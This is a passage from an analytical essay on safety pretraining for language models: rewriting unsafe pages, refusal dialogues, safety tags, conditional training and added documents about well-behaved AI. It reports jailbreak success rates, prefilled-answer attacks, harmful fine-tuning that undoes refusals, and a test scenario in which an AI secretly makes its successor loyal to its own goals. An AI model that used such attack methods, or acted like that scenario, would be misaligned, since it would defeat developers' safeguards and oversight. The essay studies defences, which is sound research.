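The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then trained a small classifier on those scores. The classifier and a larger language model each scored the pages meant for training, and the researchers used the higher score to decide what to do with each page.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
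|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept unchanged |
| 1–3 | Anything from mild swearing to stereotypes and prejudiced remarks | Rewritten as educational text |
| 4–5 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, threats | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

The rubric is strict enough that a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government scores 4. The scoring instructions mention context and tone but include no rule about quotations, so the Northtown report would probably score 3 for Mr Hale's remark, even though the reporter only passes it on.

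On a test sample, the two scorers together caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher. About one unsafe page in twenty would have kept its original wording and stayed among the safe pages. The scorers also flagged many pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0, so the rewriter probably received a lot of harmless text.

Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. For each page, software picked a style at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and a child. The published prompts all specify a middle-school audience, roughly eleven to fourteen years old. Most include instructions to keep the main ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even when read on its own.

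Maini and colleagues arrived by trial and error at the rule that each sentence must be safe out of context. When they asked for a summary without explicit details, the rewriter left out too much. When they asked for a disclaimer at the start, the text was wordy and still lacked key points. They got the best results by asking for a script that followed the rule and that a teacher could read aloud. In that prompt, they warn about "potentially harmful ideas, quotes, and knowledge" and let the rewriter filter them out at its discretion, but they also forbid it to eliminate any of the ideas. It isn't obvious how the rewriter can follow both instructions when a page's main idea is an insult.

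### From a postcard to a talk with a parent

Maini and colleagues illustrate the method with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is website clutter, including an invitation to join the conversation.

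In the rewritten version, a child asks what is happening in an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent replies that it is a very sad picture, and that some people in their country once did hurtful things called lynchings. When the child asks why, the parent mentions racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

The parent gives a moral explanation that the caption lacks. But these opening exchanges leave out Duluth, the year and the trade in souvenirs, and that trade may be the most disturbing fact on the page. They also add trees that the caption doesn't mention.

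The original page also has no bigoted speaker. The caption's writer described the postcard neutrally, and the rewriter replaced that voice with a disapproving one. So we can't learn from this example what the method does to a voice like Mr Hale's.

The rule about single sentences is more informative, because it excludes "Northtowners are thieves" however strongly the next sentence condemns it. This method therefore mostly removes the harmful voice instead of framing it. A model trained on such pages may fail to talk like Mr Hale simply because the pages don't quote him. If it does talk like him, it may have learned to from other text, so that wouldn't show that framing fails.

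The rewriter surely let some harmful sentences through, but nobody seems to have counted them. Maini and colleagues compared how often a list of phrases appeared before and after rewriting, and found the phrases much rarer afterwards. However, the list's phrases for hate include "bigoted language" and "racist insult", which people use to describe hateful speech but seldom use when engaging in it. The drop in their frequency is therefore a poor measure of how much hateful speech is left.

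The experiments on filtering suggested that a model can rebuild a hateful manner from other people's text but can't easily reconstruct missing facts. Rewriting removes the manner and tries to keep the facts, so even if the rewriter follows its instructions, a model could still learn that Mr Hale accuses the council of stealing the flood money in 1987, and then tell the story in a hateful manner learned elsewhere. Keeping the facts is useful when the text is accurate history, but when it contains slander or dangerous instructions, the method depends on the rewriter identifying ideas that should be removed.

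### Whether the original pages stayed

All this assumes that the rewritten pages replaced the originals. If the originals had stayed in the training data, the model would still have been trained on Mr Hale's words with the ordinary loss, and a teacher's version would have appeared elsewhere in the data.

Maini and colleagues never state outright whether they kept the original pages alongside the rewritten ones, but several signs suggest they removed them. Their comparison of training mixtures starts with raw web pages, then switches to pages scoring 0 only, and then adds rewritten pages to those. Sam and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, describe their own runs as training on safe pages until the rewritten ones are added. The group's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also lists models named after pages scoring 0, rephrased pages scoring 1 to 3 and refusals for scores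 4 and 5. This evidence doesn't settle what the researchers did in the runs where they also tagged unsafe text, since those runs required some unsafe text to tag.

### Turning the worst pages into refusals

For pages scoring 4 or 5, a language model wrote a conversation between a user and an assistant. The user makes a harmful request that draws on problematic elements of the original page. The assistant declines without judging the user, explains what is wrong with the request and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. If Mr Hale had posted a long rant full of slurs, the user might ask for a leaflet calling Northtowners thieves, and the assistant might offer to help with a letter to the council about crime instead.

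In chat training, the loss usually excludes the user's side of a conversation, but it apparently included both sides of these refusal dialogues. Sam and colleagues write that they added the dialogues to the pretraining text, and they describe their interventions as ordinary text that the model predicts, with no change to the loss. The model is therefore trained to write the harmful request as well as the refusal. Maini and colleagues also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so in some dialogues a student might make the request and a teacher refuse it.

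The refusal dialogues are thus the only part of the method that frames a harmful voice, and premise 1 fully applies to that voice. The voice is limited because the requester asks for the leaflet and never writes it. But a request can repeat the accusation, and someone who asks for hateful leaflets has opinions that help to predict what he asks for next. Maini and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests, not how readily the models wrote such requests. If the argument is right, a prompt that introduces a student with a grudge against Northtown should lead the models to write them.

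Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the dialogues as moral lessons in the third person, like articles on an educational website. The model was instructed to focus on the ethical principle rather than the particular exchange. This replaces the requester with a writer who explains why it is wrong to spread accusations about a whole town.

### Attack success after harmless training

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text to find out how much each kind contributed. They then gave all the models chat training that included examples of refusing, after which the models in their main comparison refused nearly every harmful request. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

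| Pretraining text | Attack success after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% |
| Pages scoring 0 only | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst. Maini and colleagues explain that it had never seen unsafe patterns, so it had not learned how to respond to them. That may be right, but chat training included refusals for all the models, and a five-point gap between two models is small enough to be worth replicating.

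Adding rewritten pages lowered attack success by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues lowered it by a further 8.5, and moral lessons by a further 5.1. Moral lessons therefore brought the smallest gain in Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they say it was the largest. The lessons were added last, so they may have had less room to help. The effect of the refusal dialogues is the least surprising, because they are direct practice for the test.

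The comparison between safe pages and rewritten ones is the most relevant to the rival expectation. Training on harmful subjects presented in an educational tone made these models less compliant than training without those subjects. This doesn't show that the moral commentary was responsible, because the researchers didn't try rewriting the pages in a neutral tone. They also didn't test a mixture that kept the original words on the page with a warning or a rebuttal, which is the comparison needed for the argument about Mr Hale.

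One argument for rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them was that deletion loses knowledge, but the results give this little support. On TriviaQA, a test of general facts, the model trained on raw pages scored 35.2%, the one trained only on safe pages 34.6%, and the one trained with rewritten pages 33.0%. Rewriting did slightly better than the other two on average across nine tests. None of these tests specifically covers the history or science found on harmful pages, so they could have missed changes in knowledge of those subjects.

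The effect of the interventions also depended on when they began. Sam and colleagues pretrained models of the same size and introduced the interventions at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the interventions began at 20% or 60%. After fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, models whose interventions began at the start or at 20% did better. The researchers also ran an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply. Models whose interventions began at 20% or 60% resisted it better than models that had them from the start or not at all. Similar text thus had different effects depending on when the model read it, which is hard to explain if training text simply fills a model with a fixed set of voices.

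### What a refused request reveals about a voice

Attack success mostly measures how one character, the assistant, responds to requests. It can show that a model is able to produce harmful text. A model that writes a poem praising the Nazis on request can write in that voice, under that kind of prompt, at least at the measured rate.

By this standard, every model in the ablation could still produce harmful text. Fine-tuning on school mathematics doesn't teach a model to write abuse, so it must have uncovered abilities the models already had, as the cookery books did in the earlier example. The model trained with all the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons complied with a fifth of the requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with more than two fifths. If the signs above are right, neither had seen many harmful pages in their original form. They may have learned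 from pages that the scorers missed, or built the harmful text out of innocent material. Some requests may also need no hateful voice, since the tests cover malware and fraud as well as hatred. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure hateful speech alone.

We learn much less from a refusal. The assistant may decline even though the model would write the same text as a line in a novel. A model may also fail because it doesn't know how to write working malware, which is unrelated to the voices it has learned.

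Low attack success can also mean that the teacher's voice has become more likely, while a different prompt could still elicit Mr Hale's. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and it was instructed not to count answers that only discuss or analyse the harmful behaviour. If someone asks for a speech against Northtowners and the model replies with a talk about why such speeches are wrong, the judge should count the answer as safe. A model trained on billions of tokens of teachers' scripts is quite likely to reply this way.

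Maini and colleagues also tested base models, which have no trained assistant persona to affect the result. They turned harmful requests into the openings of texts for the models to continue, which is closer to opening Mr Hale's quotation mark. An ordinary base model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time, and a safety-pretrained one 11%. The difference is large, but an average of 11% might mean that every opening leads to harmful text about one time in nine, or that one opening in nine leads to it every time. In the second case, some voices would be as easy to produce as before. The test also used only openings derived from requests, so it doesn't show what happens when a prompt introduces a bigot by name and quotes him at length.

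### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Another approach is to leave the harmful pages unchanged and add better ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether the many stories and articles about treacherous AI make a model behave badly when it plays the part of an AI. They had language models write documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice, does the right thing and has reasons for avoiding the alternative. The documents were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries, and made up about 1% of the training text.

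The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most of the material about AI removed, including stories with villains like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus documents about AI, which behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

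The test had 4,174 questions addressed to "an AI assistant", each with a good option and a bad one. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the share of bad choices.

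| Training text | Situations covered by documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad one half the time, so the ordinary model was close to chance, as was the one trained on extra stories of bad behaviour. Training on the documents about good behaviour made the model clearly favour the good option, even in new situations. Some of that effect could come from a general tendency to choose options that sound responsible, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions and answers in a similar style.

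The effect survived chat training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the added good documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more examples of a bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later, as in the experiments with 4chan.

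This result is among the best support for the view that a model learns disapproval from its training text. Each good document mentions the bad action and rejects it, and the model became much less likely to choose that action. But the model had also trained on all the web's stories about treacherous AI, with the ordinary loss on every word. It scored 9% with those stories left in, and removing them made little further difference. The simplest explanation is that the documents changed which character the model expects behind the words "AI assistant", which is a change in weight of the kind premise 3 describes.

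One would have to prompt for the treacherous characters to find out whether the model can still produce them. The figures above all come from questions put to an AI assistant, and the researchers also told the model it was an AI in their personality tests. We can't tell from these results whether the same model would write a convincing HAL if a story called for one, or how it would choose on behalf of a dishonest politician. Tice and colleagues define what they study as the behaviour a base model draws on when acting as a particular persona, so a result for the assistant needn't hold for other personas.

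### Inserting a disapproving voice into the page

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Northtown report in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, because they kept the harmful pages and added a second voice to them. They used the safety classifier from Maini and colleagues to find documents scoring 3 or higher, which made up 5.5% of their training text. They then added an equal amount of harmless text so that the new voice wouldn't appear only alongside harmful text.

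At a random point in each of these documents, the researchers inserted a special marker and a short first-person comment (53 tokens on average). A language model wrote the comments by following a constitution, here a document setting out the values the researchers wanted. They gave it only the text before the insertion. In the Northtown report, the comment might come straight after Mr Hale's accusation and read, "I wouldn't repeat this, because it blames a whole town without evidence." The report would then continue with Ms Ortiz.

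The model trains on both the original words and the comment, and only the marker is exempt from the loss. It therefore still learns to predict Mr Hale's "thieves" as much as it would without the comment. In a long rant, much of the abuse would come after the comment, so the model would also practise continuing the abuse after somebody had objected to it. Minder and colleagues write that their method installs the desired persona "among a multitude of other personas", and they don't claim to remove any voices. According to the argument, framing has almost the same effect.

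Chat training then has to attach the assistant to this new voice, a step called persona binding. The models were trained on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers include similar first-person reflections. When the same questions were paired with ordinary answers instead, the benefits of the earlier training shrank. This suggests that the assistant doesn't automatically adopt a well-behaved voice from the training text.

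Their main models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, and some in both. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without comments and another with the loss masked on every token of the harmful documents, so that it learned nothing from them. All the models then went through the same chat training.

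Models trained on the comments from the start were best at choosing answers that complied with the constitution. They also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as one in which an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are false and has to decide whether to report them. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Training on the comments only in the final stage brought little improvement on either test. On the dilemmas, the advantage of including the comments from the start was about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair of models and 19 in the larger pair, although the larger models had also trained on five times as much text.

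Jailbreak resistance followed a different pattern. All the models trained on comments resisted better than both comparison models, including the one with the harmful documents masked out, and introducing the comments only in the final stage of training worked at least as well as including them from the start. One of the eight tests hides harmful requests in instructions to role-play as someone other than the usual assistant, but the overall figure averages its results with those from quite different attacks.

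Adding disapproving comments to a harmful page therefore seems to improve the assistant more than deleting the page does, even though the harmful speakers stay in the training text. This is useful to a company that lets the public talk only to the assistant, but it doesn't show how the comments affected the model's predictions of the harmful speakers. Because a marker shows exactly where the disapproving voice begins, the model could learn to disapprove after the marker and predict Mr Hale just as before everywhere else.

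Minder and colleagues have published their models, including copies saved during pretraining, so others could check this. They could take hateful pages that none of the models had read, remove any comments, and compare the losses of two base models, one trained with comments from the start and one trained without them. If the losses were about equal, the comments would have added a voice without changing Mr Hale's. If the model trained with comments had a clearly higher loss on the hateful words, but not on harmless words in the same style, that would be evidence that the disapproving comments had changed how it predicts the hateful speaker.

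## Keeping the harmful words and labelling them

Minder and colleagues inserted comments that gave reasons, but a label can be as short as one token. Labelling is the cleanest test of the argument about framing, because the harmful words stay on the page with their ordinary loss. A model trained on labelled pages has been trained to predict Mr Hale's exact words, which rewriting may have removed.

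### A good mark and a bad mark

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, from 2023, and called it conditional training. Software splits each document into sentences, and a classifier estimates how likely each one is to be toxic. Sentences below a threshold get a "good" mark in front of them and the rest get a "bad" one. If $c^i$ is the mark on sentence $x^i$, and $h^i$ is everything before that mark, the loss for the document is

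$$L = -\sum_{i}\Big[\log p(c^i \mid h^i) + \log p(x^i \mid c^i, h^i)\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to predict which mark comes next, and the second trains it to write the sentence given its mark. Mr Hale's words count fully in the second term. The model therefore learns one distribution for sentences after a good mark and another for sentences after a bad mark. When people use the model, the software supplies the good mark and blocks the bad one.

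A mark of this kind is an unusual frame because it carries information about the words themselves, whereas "Mr Hale said" identifies a speaker. If the classifier always flags the accusation, no training sentence with a good mark ends in "Northtowners are thieves". After a good mark and 'Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are', an accurate model should predict something harmless. So the mark can change the model's prediction of what Mr Hale says, as well as of whether he is speaking. A newspaper's disapproval is much weaker evidence about his next word, since disapproving articles often quote insults.

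Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. Each model wrote 4,096 short passages without a prompt, and the classifier estimated the probability that each passage was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way and 0.0011 for the one trained with marks, about thirteen times lower. The labelled model also scored lower than one trained only on documents that passed a toxicity filter, so on this measure labelling abuse worked better than deleting it. But the filter judged documents by their average score and may have let through toxic sentences in otherwise mild pages. The same classifier also assigned the marks and scored the results, so any kind of insult it overlooks would be neither marked in training nor counted in the scores.

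All of the labelled model's passages began with the good mark. Korbak and colleagues report no score for text written after the bad mark, which is the number that matters most for the argument about Mr Hale. A rough calculation suggests what to expect. If the labelled model has learned its training text about as well as the ordinary one, its toxicity averaged over both marks should be about 0.0141. Suppose that one sentence in ten has a bad mark. Then the toxicity $t$ after a bad mark satisfies

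$$0.9 \times 0.0011 + 0.1 \times t = 0.0141,$$

so $t$ is about 0.13, more than a hundred times the score after a good mark. If half of all sentences have a bad mark, $t$ is only about 0.027. The true share may be large, because the published threshold seems to count a sentence as bad if the classifier gave it more than about one chance in 1,800 of being toxic. Many "bad" sentences were probably just a little rude. The calculation treats passages like single sentences, so it is no substitute for generating a few thousand passages after the bad mark and scoring them.

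The nearest thing to such a test is a search for prompts that bring out abuse. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote unfinished sentences likely to have offensive endings. The most successful ones served as examples for the next round, and the search ran for ten rounds. Every prompt to the labelled model began with the good mark, and the bad mark remained blocked. The worst prompts for the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, while the worst for the labelled model averaged 0.16. Two of the three worst prompts listed for the labelled model are insults that start with an opening quotation mark. Three examples are weak evidence, but Gehman and colleagues also noticed quotation marks in the harmless openings that led models to produce abuse. The good mark made abuse harder to bring out but did not rule it out, and the scores were still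 rising after ten rounds.

Korbak and colleagues also introduced the marks late, after half or nine tenths of ordinary training, which reduced toxicity less than using them throughout. In a parallel experiment on leaks of personal information, such as email addresses, the search needed ten rounds to extract as much from the fully labelled model as it extracted from a late-labelled one in one round. Part of the difference may come from adding new tokens to a partly trained model, which made it worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run.

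A label doesn't have to be a judgement of the text. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, report lower toxicity after adding either a raw toxicity score or a plain-language instruction to the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a more neutral label, the web address of the source. On the measure that Korbak and colleagues used, a model trained with addresses wrote less toxic text when prompted with the address of English Wikipedia. The same prompt also helped a model trained without addresses, but less. Since a web address doesn't rate the text, the good mark may also work simply because it accompanies inoffensive text in training, without the model having learned any disapproval of insults.

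### Tags inside unsafe text

Maini and colleagues added labels to their mixture of rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. They inserted a special token at random positions in text they had scored as unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success.

Because the positions are random, a model can't learn exactly where a tag will come, but it can learn how often. In text that is certainly unsafe, its best prediction is a probability of about 0.05 at each position, and in safe text it is zero. If $u$ is the probability, given the text so far, that the passage is unsafe, then

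$$p(\text{tag}) \approx 0.05\,u.$$

The tag's probability is therefore a running estimate of how unsafe the text is, and software can read it without ever printing the tag.

Maini and colleagues use this estimate in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. An ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished answers at once. At each step it extends them with their most probable next tokens, then keeps the versions with the highest overall probability. Before making that selection, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the tag comes next after each extended answer and discards the half of the candidates where it is highest. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates.

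Suppose the search is choosing the next word after 'Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are', and the model gives the tag a probability of 0.040 after "thieves", 0.045 after "liars", 0.002 after "farmers" and 0.001 after "proud". The search drops "thieves" and "liars", even if "thieves" was the most probable word. But it compares candidates only with each other, so it will keep an insult if the alternatives are worse. It also doesn't change the probability that the model gives to "thieves", so anyone who runs the model with ordinary sampling will get the accusation as often as the model has learned to produce it.

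After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model trained with tags since pretraining, and about 30% of the time against a model that had standard pretraining and tags only in chat training. Maini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with tags doesn't eliminate unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining.

However, the two models differed in more than the timing of the tags. The first had also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which lowered attack success to 20.0% even without tags. The second apparently had not, so it should be compared with the model trained on raw web pages, at 38.8%. If so, early tags lowered attack success by about 12 points and late tags by about 9. Early tags still eliminated a larger share of the remaining successful attacks, 58% against 23%, but comparing the final rates of 8% and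 30% overstates their advantage.

### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, criticize placing tags at random because a tag may come before the harmful words have appeared. They say that the tags are much less effective without the special search. Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, uses software to group the sentences of each document into passages of up to about a hundred words. A small classifier judges each passage, and a verdict of "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, is inserted directly after it. An end-of-text token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there.

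The verdicts add a new voice to the document, a commentator with a tiny vocabulary who speaks about every hundred words. Each verdict applies to a passage rather than to one speaker. The whole Northtown report would fit into one passage, so a single verdict would cover Mr Hale, Ms Ortiz and the reporter.

The position of the label also determines what the model learns from it. Conditional training puts the mark before the sentence, so the model learns $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a sentence given its mark. Here the model learns $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a verdict given the passage, because the verdict comes last. Training on the verdict does not directly make the passage less probable. When the model predicts "thieves", the verdict hasn't appeared yet, and the word has its ordinary loss. The model therefore learns to write Mr Hale's accusation before calling it unsafe and stopping.

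Li, Tang and colleagues put similar verdicts into the assistant's answers during chat training. Each answer also begins with a verdict on the user's request, so the model can refuse before writing anything harmful.

Their main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared the model trained with verdicts to one trained without them and to the model that Maini and colleagues released. All three refused nearly every direct request, but the model trained with verdicts resisted best when attackers wrote the beginning of its answer, for example "Sure, here is", or searched for strings of text that would make it comply.

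The differences were largest after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Attack success rose above 75% for both comparison models, and was still above 60% when the released model used Safe Beam Search, but it was 7% for the model with verdicts. These figures depend on a company controlling how customers fine-tune and run the model. The researchers mixed about thirty of their own chat examples into the attacker's data for all the models. For the model with verdicts, they also began every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, its attack success was 79.5% rather than 7% after harmful fine-tuning, and 20.75% rather than zero after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

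Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a model that was given verdicts only in chat training. It identified 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on them since pretraining. The extra training raised false alarms from 2.3% to 5.1% of all flagged answers. When they repeated the comparison with models of up to four billion parameters, the models that learned the verdicts late improved quickly with size but did not catch up. Early verdicts may matter less for much larger models.

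Another experiment used invented drugs and effects so that the researchers could control everything the models read. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counted as ordinary medical knowledge, but naming drug B to someone who wanted to cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the texts and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models by supplying the start of the answer, either a false "Safe" verdict or the word "the", whichever worked better. They also tested the models after harmless fine-tuning.

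| Treatment of the harmful statements | Attack success with the start supplied | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to describe the danger | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Deleted, with verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model must have derived harmful answers by reversing harmless statements. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought attack success close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting was less effective than deletion, presumably because the new text still connected the drug with the effect while condemning its use. The verdicts helped a great deal, but that model's training text did not include the harmful statements, so its results show the value of learning to check one's own answers and leave untested the effect of keeping harmful words and labelling them.

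### Does labelling teach the harm it marks?

Wang and colleagues object that control tokens only suppress what a model has already learned to write. This is correct for conditional training, because the full loss still applies to the bad sentences. Korbak and colleagues claim that their method works "without learning to regurgitate undesirable content", but they tested this only with the good mark in place. Placing a verdict after a passage also leaves the loss on the passage's words unchanged.

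Wang and colleagues expect attackers to bypass the labels, but they didn't test a labelled model. The strongest support for their view is the 20.75% attack success that Li, Tang and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on mathematics. That training must have uncovered an ability the model already had. The 79.5% success after fine-tuning on harmful examples is harder to interpret, because those examples may also have taught the model something new.

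It is less clear whether a forged label would make matters much worse. Suppose Mr Hale's voice has a weight of 1% in an unsigned post, and a bad mark appears on all his sentences and on 10% of sentences overall. Adding the bad mark to the post then raises his weight from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds that the voice is his by 11. In the earlier example, one telling phrase multiplied the odds by 300, so an attacker would gain more from quoting Mr Hale than from forging the mark. Removing the good mark could still matter a lot, because it was keeping the weight of his voice low. The false "Safe" verdicts in the invented medical world also had little success, but that model had never trained on the harmful statements.

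Korbak and colleagues provide the closest comparison between labelling harmful words and changing the loss on them. Their model trained with an unlikelihood loss on toxic sentences resisted the search for toxic prompts much better than the labelled model. But it was much worse at predicting the last words of ordinary passages, and in the experiment on personal information the same method was the least resistant of all. Penalizing harmful words can thus suppress a hateful voice more thoroughly than labelling them, but it can also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and it doesn't work for every kind of harm.

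Supporters of labelling reply that it makes harmful text easier to recognize and therefore to avoid. Maini and colleagues expect their tag to help a model form separate internal representations of safe and unsafe text. The share of unsafe answers identified rose from 80.4% to 91.2%, which supports the claim about recognition. Conditional training offers some evidence of avoidance, since the model trained on labelled documents wrote less toxic text than the one trained on filtered documents.

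But a model can learn to recognize harmful text without practice at writing it, as the masked models of Wang and colleagues showed without any labels. The reply is therefore a good reason to let the model read Mr Hale's words, but a weaker reason to train it to produce them. A developer could mask the loss on an unsafe passage and still train the model to write the verdict that follows. None of these papers reports trying this.

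## When models learn the statement and not the warning

A label or a rebuttal can limit what a model learns from Mr Hale's words only if training connects the two. Premise 3 assumes this, since it treats a frame as information about who is speaking or how to take what follows. Much of the evidence for the premise comes from prompts given to trained models. But experiments with invented facts suggest that a model can use a warning correctly when it reads one in a prompt and still learn nothing from one in training.

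### A gold medal for Ed Sheeran

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated a varied set of documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, explaining that the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put reminders directly before and after each sentence that mentioned the claim.

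The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions of four types, including open questions, fill-in-the-gap questions, and checks on whether the model was only parroting the claim. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes one question in which a person who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asks whether they or Sheeran would win a race. Models trained on the documents with warnings answered that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin".

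The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true. "Belief" means no more than that here.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. Reminders around every relevant sentence did not help much either. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

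Failure to understand the warnings can't be the main cause, because the same model mostly rejected the claims when it had the documents in its prompt. Models do misread negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a question was negated, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Such errors might explain some of the 15.3%, but not the rise to 88.6%.

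Premise 3 therefore describes fairly well how this model reads a frame, but not how it learns from one. According to the argument about framing, a model trained on a disapproving page should assert the bad claim only in the voice that made it. Here the model also asserted the claim as the assistant, its default voice, when answering ordinary questions with no document in the prompt. Framing was supposed to change which voice is likely, but it barely changed how often the model asserted the claim in its default voice.

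Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had reported an earlier sign of this in *Believe It or Not*, after fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on false documents that opened with a disclaimer. One version of the disclaimer said only that the text was false, another listed which parts were false, and a third called it "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it could trust the documents, it easily spotted the disclaimers. Mayne and colleagues used longer warnings and a somewhat different recipe for the documents, and found that models came to believe even a claim as absurd as Sheeran's medal.

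### Denials inside the sentence

Mayne and colleagues next added the truth to the warnings, for instance that Noah Lyles won the race. This lowered the average belief rate to 39.9%. The corrections worked least well for the most plausible claims.

Putting the denial inside the claim worked much better. The researchers generated new documents that described two of the claims as myths, using sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief rates were 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

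The 7% was for a claim about Brennan Holloway, an invented man who, according to the documents, is not a dentist. In open conversation, the model denied that he was one. But when it filled in a missing word about his work, it sometimes wrote "dentist", probably because dentistry appeared so often alongside his name in the documents. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the loss masked on words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. A model can therefore learn a denial correctly and still learn an association between the words in it.

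The comparison between warnings and local denials isn't perfectly controlled, because the documents differed in more than the position of the word "not". Those with local denials discussed a myth throughout, whereas the originals told the false story in full and then labeled it false. The comparison also covered only two claims. But the difference in results is so large that the form of the denial very probably matters.

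### Fiction, bad sources and warnings about behaviour

Newspaper readers usually judge how seriously to take a quotation from the type of text or the speaker's reputation, rather than from explicit warnings that it is false. Mayne and colleagues therefore tested four other frames on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One called the claims fictional, and another gave them a 3% chance of being true. The news report mentions a frame that attributed them to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. The model's average belief rate rose from 12.0% before training to above 97% with every frame, including when the frame appeared around each relevant sentence.

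In an informal follow-up posted online, an experimenter fine-tuned a model on documents about one false claim, varying the introduction but keeping its length about the same. Introductions that flatly denied the claim did little to reduce the model's belief in it, as before. But attributing the story to a well-known fiction writer, or quoting a credible expert who called it false, reduced belief significantly. The experimenter thought this was because such framings are common in the model's earlier training data, whereas a bare announcement that a document is false is unusual.

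If familiar frames really work better, that would be good news for anyone who hopes that a model will learn from ordinary journalism. But a reader pointed out that the experiment used only one claim, so the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim regardless of the frame. The experimenter agreed that differences in phrasing were largely responsible, and added that any mention of athletics or medals in the introduction seemed to make a big difference. A proper test would need many claims and closely matched wording.

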